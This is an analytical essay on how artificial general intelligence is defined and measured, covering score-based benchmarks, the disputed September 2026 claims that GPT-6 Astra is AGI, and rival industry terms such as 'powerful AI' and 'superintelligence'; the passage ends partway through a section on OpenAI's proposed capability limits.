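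Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, including nearly all the physicists of 1911. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that demand what only a genius can do. Hassabis has a reasonable answer. He wants to know whether machines can do everything human brains have shown to be possible, and Einstein's was a human brain. The test is therefore a sensible standard for Legg's full AGI, but a poor way to decide whether a machine has general intelligence at all, because most people have it and would fail the test.

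The test would also be hard to run and to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 is tiny compared with what current models train on, so a system might fail only for lack of data, though Hassabis could reply that Einstein read far less. A success would not count if a few modern documents had slipped into the training data or an examiner had hinted at curved space. The test also does not measure the consistency across all cognitive tasks that Hassabis asks for, since a system that derived general relativity might still be unable to keep track of a three-week project.

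In DeepMind's taxonomy, making discoveries is one small part of problem solving. A system could score in the 99th percentile of the proposed human sample on all ten faculties and still fail the Einstein test, because being in the top 1% of adults is not enough to derive general relativity.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its 33 authors include Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

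The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which rests on a century of studies in which people took many different mental tests. Researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to look for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, for instance, one underlying ability may explain both. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least loosely.

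Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten domains worth ten points each. The scores below are theirs.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
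| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
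| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The table's scores for individual abilities are much more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

Predicting when a model will score 100% from the rise in total scores assumes that whatever raised the mathematics score will eventually improve memory storage too. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten domains did not improve at all, including memory storage, which stayed at 0 out of 10 and would remain there if its own trend continued.

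Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a sample of people. Burnell and colleagues rightly criticise existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. Their example questions cover topics from calculus to the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing figures, in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would lose points. Nobody has measured what a typical graduate scores, but if it were 80%, a machine could be as capable as that graduate and still be 20 points short of "AGI".

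### What an average hides

A system that scores 90% in each of ten domains has the same average as one that scores 100% in nine and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage. But the second system would start each day with no memory of the job. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and call the condition "amnesia". They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

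Another option is to change the kind of average. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

$$A=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{10}}{10}\qquad\qquad G=\sqrt[10]{s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_{10}}$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so strengths elsewhere cannot make up for it.

| System | Nine domains | Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
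|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uneven | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Uneven, with a trace of memory | 100% | 1% | 90.1% | 63% |

The geometric mean separates the two systems, but it is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If a system went from no memory to almost none, its score would jump from 0% to 63%, though its user would hardly notice a difference.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise. Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, *p*:

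$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\dots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes weak spots even more. Fourati calculates the result for every value from −1 to 1 and averages them. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, down from the 58% that Fourati uses as its ordinary average. (The current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper has 57%.)

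Fourati is right that a high average should not make up for a missing ability, but the exact scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as the range of *p*. On this measure, the even system above scores 90% and the uneven one about 36%. If Fourati had averaged only over values of *p* from 0 to 1, the uneven system would have scored about 71%.

The result also depends on how zeros are treated. Fourati replaces them with a very small number so that the formulas still work, and so reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With the scores in the table above, the geometric mean is 0% if the zero stays. Replacing the zero with 0.0001% raises the mean to about 15%, and replacing it with 1% raises it to 39%, although no examiner could tell those two memory scores apart.

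The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains too, and GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 5% when all its parts count equally. It falls because GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", which the examiners test with a card-sorting game whose rules the player has to guess. A list with more parts is more likely to include a zero, so a longer and more careful list could make the same system look worse.

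Fourati supports the scores by comparing them with results on other tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and an easier benchmark would have matched a much higher figure for GPT-5. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

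*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) replaces averaging with a minimum score for each family of abilities. A system must reach every minimum, and only its worst result in each family counts. The amnesiac system would fail, whatever its other scores. DeepMind's idea of a system above the median on all ten faculties works in much the same way. Someone still has to choose the minimums, and a system just below one of them fails along with a system far below all of them. A pass mark is therefore better for deciding whether a system qualifies than for tracking progress.

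The weights have a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain ten points to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one domain of school learning instead of three, GPT-4 would drop from 27% to 19% and GPT-5 from 57% to 47%. DeepMind treats speed as a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without the speed domain, GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 60%.

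The choice of weighting and mean doesn't affect whether a system is AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every domain whichever is used. The choice does affect claims about distance, such as "57% of the way to AGI", and most people are likely to use the score that way.

### Human categories and machine abilities

A deeper objection is that the ten domains describe how people differ. Factor analysis finds abilities that vary together across a population. People with good working memory tend to reason well, for example, so a short memory test gives some evidence of how well they reason. A machine can repeat a list of 10,000 numbers perfectly because the list is in its input, but doing so is almost no evidence of how well it reasons. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a machine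 as in a person, and said researchers should check this before using them.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the abilities of many AI systems rise together as developers use more computing power to train them. So machines may have something like general ability too. But that would not show that their abilities fall into the same ten groups as people's, and GPT-5's marks for mathematics and memory suggest that a machine's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's.

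A better reply is that the list can be useful even if it doesn't describe how machines work. If AGI means matching people, a list of what people can do is the obvious place to start. A driving test similarly covers what drivers need to do, whatever engine the car has. Burnell and colleagues defend their taxonomy in roughly this way. They expect some human faculties to matter little for machines, and note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

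I think this reply works for the list but not for the short tests. A psychologist can learn a lot from an hour of testing because a century of research connects the results to how people do at school and at work, but researchers have no such history for machines. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they still need evidence of how each faculty relates to real tasks. Until they have it, a low score on a faculty is a good reason to look for problems, but a high score is much weaker evidence that there are none.

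### When a tool does the remembering

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", can hide a model's missing abilities. Developers make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model a huge context window, so that it can reread everything each time, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. The researchers consider these methods inefficient and think they break down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They would prefer a model with a part that keeps changing as it learns.

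Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge measures searching if it allows web searches. Their partial solution is to give the human sample the same tools, which at least makes the comparison fair.

The disagreement affects the scores of current models. Many chatbots now save notes about their users, and those notes can supply the answers to several of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tasks, such as recalling yesterday's grocery list. One grader might award points because the system gives the right answer, while another might refuse because the model itself has learned nothing. Memory storage is worth ten points, so their scores for the same product could differ by up to that much. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5,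 so it did not show how Hendrycks and colleagues would decide.

An examiner could find out whether notes are good enough by testing a system where they are likely to fail. Someone who has spent three weeks in a new job knows many things that nobody thought to write down, such as which manager hates long emails or which supplier always delivers late. The examiner could give the system and people with notebooks the same three weeks of work, then ask them about details that seemed unimportant at the time. If the system did as well as the people, an employer would have little reason to care where it stored what it learned.

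## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI had not formally declared AGI, though many readers thought it had.

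### What OpenAI did and didn't declare

Brockman first gave his view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. "In some ways," he said, "we're into the AGI era now." He didn't know whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he expected it to happen "somewhere in there." He also called AGI "almost this blurry thing" that people define for themselves.

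Brockman was firmer with reporters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he added, "I do leave it up to the reader," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted.

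Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes an account from The New Stack in which Brockman did not say yes. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, since the clause in the Microsoft deal had ended, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the launch message on its developer forum use "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

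Some press accounts attributed Brockman's opinion to OpenAI. Kagi News (2026) reported that the company had said Astra "crossed the threshold" of AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter. Franzen (2026) also cited the charter in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, but wrote only that the company thought Astra "likely" marked the onset of AGI. The Next Web used a different OpenAI definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". Brockman's quoted remarks contain neither definition.

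If he did mean the charter's, OpenAI published little to support the claim. Its own benchmark, GDPval, compares AI with experienced professionals on realistic work tasks, but the launch materials give no GDPval score for Astra. They do include scores on two tests of computer work across professions, Agents' Last Exam (59.3%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). Those scores measure how much of the work Astra got right, not whether it outperformed the people who do such work for a living.

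OpenAI's other leaders were less sure than Brockman. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that in late August Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way to AGI, while Sam Altman said it was "not quite" there. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes Altman as saying in a podcast interview before the briefing that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

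### Huang's changing grounds

"From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," wrote Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips behind Astra and the 400,000 due next. Nvidia sells those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but he offered no evidence for it.

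This was Huang's second declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026), and he had based the first on different grounds. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him, as a test of AGI, whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang said AGI had been achieved, because an agent might create an app that was briefly worth that much before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

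The March definition at least provided a test, but a poor one, because apps often go viral by luck. If 100,000 agents each release an app, a single success is weak evidence of any agent's intelligence. In late August, Huang told investors that AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" (quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*). That qualification concedes most of his critics' point, since they are concerned with the other tasks. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the September post dropped the March definition, and the post did not offer a new one.

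### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs the field's long-standing conference series, published its assessment on 10 September. It found that neither man had named a definition of AGI and that no test was generally accepted. It then compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The table shows some of these tests and the public evidence on Astra at the time.

| Test | What a machine has to do | Evidence on Astra |
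|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Robot student test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | None in OpenAI's launch results |
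| Employment test | Do ordinary human jobs acceptably | Indirect, from tests of computer work |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | Full results from ARC Prize |

The list also covers driving, robot control and automated science. Someone who limits AGI to mental work can fairly ignore the coffee test, but nobody had tried several of the other proposed tests on Astra either. Astra's published results came mostly from mathematics, science, software, security and office work on a computer. They are impressive, but they are a narrower basis for calling it "general" than the headlines suggested.

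The society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. The proof shows what OpenAI can build, but only the conversion is evidence of Astra's abilities.

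### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 gave the best evidence that Astra could handle something new. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a route to the end. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

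The benchmark also measures how quickly a player learns, by counting actions. Suppose people who finish a level typically need 40 moves. A system that needs 35 has worked out the rules about as fast as they did, while one that needs 400 may have tried things until something worked. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but it admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was wrong. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

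That result comes from the more favourable of two setups. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. In the other, an adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9%. With the adapter, it reached 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort, so the gap between the setups seems to come mostly from memory.

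OpenAI's launch post gives only the higher score and explains in a footnote that its setup better matches real use. There is a good argument for that setup, since a person playing the games keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, and a model that can do the same is the fairer comparison. ARC Prize also has a good argument for the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It now reports both results for each model, clearly labelled. The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

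Even a perfect score would not satisfy ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most jobs. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's result it repeated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

ARC Prize designs a harder benchmark whenever models master the last one, so a sceptic might complain that it will always say AGI has not arrived. Chollet has suggested that this should stop when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines, which is when he says AGI will be here.

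### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Hours after Huang's post, Gary Marcus replied that it contained "no evidence and no definitions" and called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had his own list, from a bet he made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. They agreed on ten tasks, taken from two of Marcus's essays. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000.

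| Task | Evidence on Astra from September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything | None in the launch results |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | High scores for finding items in very long texts, which is a different skill |
| 3. Write short biographies without obvious errors | None in the launch results |
| 4. Learn a new video game in minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple |
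| 5. Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases | Praise from a legal AI company, but no error count |
| 6. Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark |
| 7. Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | None in the launch results |
| 8. Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | None in the launch results |
| 9. Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | New results on prime numbers, well short of this |
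| 10. Turn any written proof into a form a computer can check | Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof |

Marcus thought Astra could do only one or two of the tasks, according to 0dev's short news item *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*. That is a plausible count of what OpenAI had demonstrated, most likely the fourth and tenth tasks, but a less reliable count of what Astra can do. There is no evidence yet on the film and biography tasks, though somebody could collect it in a week.

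The pass mark is a bigger problem. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports this. A system must do eight of the ten tasks to pass, and three of the ten require prize-winning work: writing a great book, writing a great film or making a great discovery. It therefore has to do at least one of those three, which hardly any human has done. That makes the list a strange test of human-level intelligence, though it's a reasonable basis for a bet about how far AI will get by 2027.

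Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had earlier endorsed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which refers to a well-educated adult. The complaint is fair, but changing definitions probably didn't affect Marcus's verdict. The earlier definition requires a full score in every domain, and Astra seems unlikely to get one for storing new memories.

The bet also differs from the September claims in that it covers AI systems in general. The judges could therefore count the Navier–Stokes proof towards the ninth task if they thought it good enough. The proof wouldn't support the claims about Astra, because Astra didn't find it.

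### The view that AGI came earlier

Before Brockman's claim, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since patients who lose their language to brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

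This verdict depends on judging systems by their breadth and setting almost no minimum for quality. By that standard, it is hard to dispute, and Astra is just a better example of something that has existed for years.

In a comment in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, set a higher standard and reached the same conclusion. They argued that current AI has human-level intelligence, judged by what it can do, which is also how people judge each other. In their view, AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does, and it would be unfair to expect perfection or mastery of every field from a machine when no person has either.

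Chen and colleagues' argument depends mostly on two choices. They compare a machine with an individual person, whereas many definitions compare it with a good practitioner of every skill, and they accept behaviour as sufficient evidence. The philosopher Ed Feser rejected their whole account of intelligence as inadequate, in a reply that Briggs recommends in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Better test scores can't resolve his objection, because it is about what the scores are supposed to measure.

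Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes a similar objection to relying on behaviour, but he also argues that real-world evidence shows current systems fall short on flexibility, generality and reliability, however well they do on benchmarks. He cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns from AI. That is weak evidence about intelligence, because a badly organised firm can get little benefit from even a capable employee. The claim about reliability is stronger, and people can test it again with each new model. Marcus wrote before Astra, so his evidence needs updating even if his conclusion still holds.

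### The view that it hasn't come

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own. Taken alone, this sounds more like an argument that AGI has arrived, because a machine that can do whatever Goertzel asks of it, and faster, would meet Shane Legg's standard of doing what people can typically do, at least for that work. But Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, so his verdict depends on requiring originality as well as competence.

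Whether Astra has any originality is partly a question of fact. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. Goertzel's description looks wrong, at least for mathematics, if Astra supplied the main idea, but he may be right if people supplied it and Astra did the calculations. OpenAI published supporting material with the proof, so mathematicians can look into this without first agreeing on what AGI means.

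Joscha Bach's objection is almost entirely about the definition. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. OpenAI's Astra was trained on more text than a person reads. Its quick learning on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the objection, because Bach also counts the enormous training that came first. His standard is stricter than human level, since a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would fail it.

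Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI. Her reason was that the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by, which better supports withholding a verdict than giving a negative one.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a riskier prediction, saying he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Examiners could check this with the second half of Legg's proposed test, the search for failures. They would have to exclude tying shoelaces, which needs hands, and they should let Astra keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as a child would. If they still found several trivial tasks that Astra failed, Brockman would need a definition of AGI that allowed for those failures.

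## Developers and governments that use other names

Much of the argument over Astra was about what "AGI" means, and several developers had already stopped using the term. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI". Meta and Microsoft each say they are building a special kind of superintelligence, a word that usually means AI far better than people at almost everything. The US government has renamed AI itself. A new name helps only if its users also settle the questions "AGI" left open, such as which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with and who decides.

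### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained the company's choice in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei found "AGI" imprecise and too full of science fiction and hype, and described "powerful AI" with a list:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
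- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks questions when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This is clearer than OpenAI's charter because it deliberately excludes plumbing and specifies how long the system must work without help. People can also check most of the items one at a time, so those who disagree can find out which item they disagree about.

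The first item is the weak one. There is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics, and a chemist who has won one may be a bad novelist. The comparison must therefore be with the best people in each field, a standard no single laureate could meet. One of Amodei's examples was proving unsolved theorems, which AI has now done with the Navier–Stokes problem. Another was writing extremely good novels, but readers will always disagree about which novels are that good, and Amodei didn't say who would decide.

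Anthropic has since used the term mainly to talk to governments and the public about the AI it expects. Its March 2025 recommendations to the White House kept the first four items but dropped those on copies and speed. They also set a slightly lower standard for ability, "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners. Amodei returned to the longer list in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of such systems.

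In its 2025 recommendations, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for AI. Officials are more likely to agree if they can picture what the chips and power stations are for, and a data centre full of geniuses is easier to picture than an abbreviation such as AGI. Anthropic therefore had an interest in a vivid description, but this one also commits the company to more than a vague description would.

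### The argument for adaptable intelligence

Alexandre Lebrun and Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence), which builds world models of physical events, such as how a cup will move if someone pushes it. In July 2026 Lebrun, the chief executive, objected to the industry's use of "AGI" and said that the company does not chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), a report in Chinese. The report suggests that this stance may help the company present itself as a "science-first" alternative.

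LeCun had already co-written a much fuller argument that February. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, begin with the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for computers, and the reverse is true of chess. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only compared with other humans, because he loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write.

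If people are specialists, a machine that matches people is not general either. The paper therefore calls definitions such as Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" inconsistent, because they use a human being as the standard for generality.

Replacing the human standard with the ability to do everything doesn't work either. A system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A method that relies on the future resembling the past does well in our world, but there are just as many possible worlds in which it does badly.

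The paper's third objection to OpenAI's charter is that its criterion is what a system can already do. An examiner would therefore need a test for every job, and the list of jobs keeps growing.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for specialised systems. Their example is AlphaFold, which probably predicts the shapes of proteins better than a system that also had to do unrelated tasks, such as folding laundry, would. Since nobody knows in advance which specialised systems the world will need, it is important that AI can learn a new speciality quickly. They call their goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

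The paper adds that SAI does not require any particular design, but that self-supervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and world models look like promising ways to achieve it. AMI Labs works on world models, so LeCun has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### Whether human breadth is still a useful standard

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

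They are right about real people, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform brain surgery. Carlsen can play chess, book a flight and learn Italian, while a chess program can only play chess. The "general" in "AGI" refers to that difference in range, even though the program would beat him at chess.

Human breadth is also the right standard for some practical questions. An employer considering whether a machine could replace an office manager needs to know how well it does the manager's work. It doesn't matter that the machine, like the manager, is bad at echolocation, which the paper mentions as something animals can do and people can't.

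The feasibility argument is weaker still when the paper uses it against DeepMind's levels of AGI, which require human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. The paper says that finite resources make such a system impossible. But a human brain does a wide range of tasks at a human level on about 20 watts, and humanity as a whole covers the rest with finite resources. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because it concerns all possible problems and DeepMind's levels cover only the ones people deal with. Many of those problems have a lot in common, and models trained on varied text have replaced many separate programs for translating or summarising. The paper itself accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure. AlphaFold shows only that specialised systems sometimes outperform general ones.

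The paper makes a better case against treating human ability as the upper limit. A machine that can find new drugs but can't write a sonnet might be worth more than one that matches a typical adult at everything, yet a definition based on the breadth of human ability would rank the first machine lower.

SAI still has the old problems. Its definition includes "any task humans can do", so it depends on the range of human abilities. It also requires a machine to beat people at each task, which makes it a harder goal in that respect than most versions of AGI. Tasks outside the human range count only if they have "utility", which the paper doesn't define, so someone still has to decide which tasks matter.

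Measuring speed of learning requires similar decisions. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and Japanese in 39 days, while another takes 15 days for each. The first is faster for an accounting firm, but the second is faster on average. These times also depend on how well a system must do a task to count as having learned it. And if only speed counts, a system that learned bookkeeping during its original training adapts to it instantly. François Chollet's definition, which the paper calls the closest to its own, deals with this by taking prior knowledge and experience into account. The paper rejects his use of people as the benchmark, but human learning times would be an obvious way to define "fast".

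### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described an AI that knows its users deeply and helps them with their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He said that glasses that see and hear what the user does would become people's main computing devices. The vision suits Meta well because the company sells such glasses and depends on billions of people using its apps for personal reasons.

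"Personal" refers to who controls the AI and what it is for. The letter doesn't specify how capable the AI must be to count as superintelligent. An assistant could know a user's goals perfectly and still give mediocre advice.

Meta also uses "superintelligence" in a more alarming sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Even if Meta intends to build only the helpful kind, calling a superintelligent system personal doesn't explain how its user would stay in charge.

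Microsoft uses "superintelligence" more narrowly. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a "humanist superintelligence" team. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and described systems that work on particular problems, within limits, and always in the service of people. Medical diagnosis was one of his main examples. The label would not cover an AI with unlimited scope and a high degree of autonomy.

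A system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor but does nothing else would be "superhuman" narrow AI on DeepMind's grid. Calling it superintelligence departs from the term's usual meaning. But the narrower goal is easier to test, because hospitals already have cases with known answers and doctors to compare the system with. The "humanist" label is harder to test, since almost any company would say its products serve humanity.

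Nine days before Suleyman introduced the label, Microsoft signed new terms with OpenAI that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. He used the label to tell customers that Microsoft would now build its own advanced models, and that these would be safer than the ones OpenAI was aiming for.

### OpenAI's limit and the scale it would need

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman had already called AGI an unhelpful term. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

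OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

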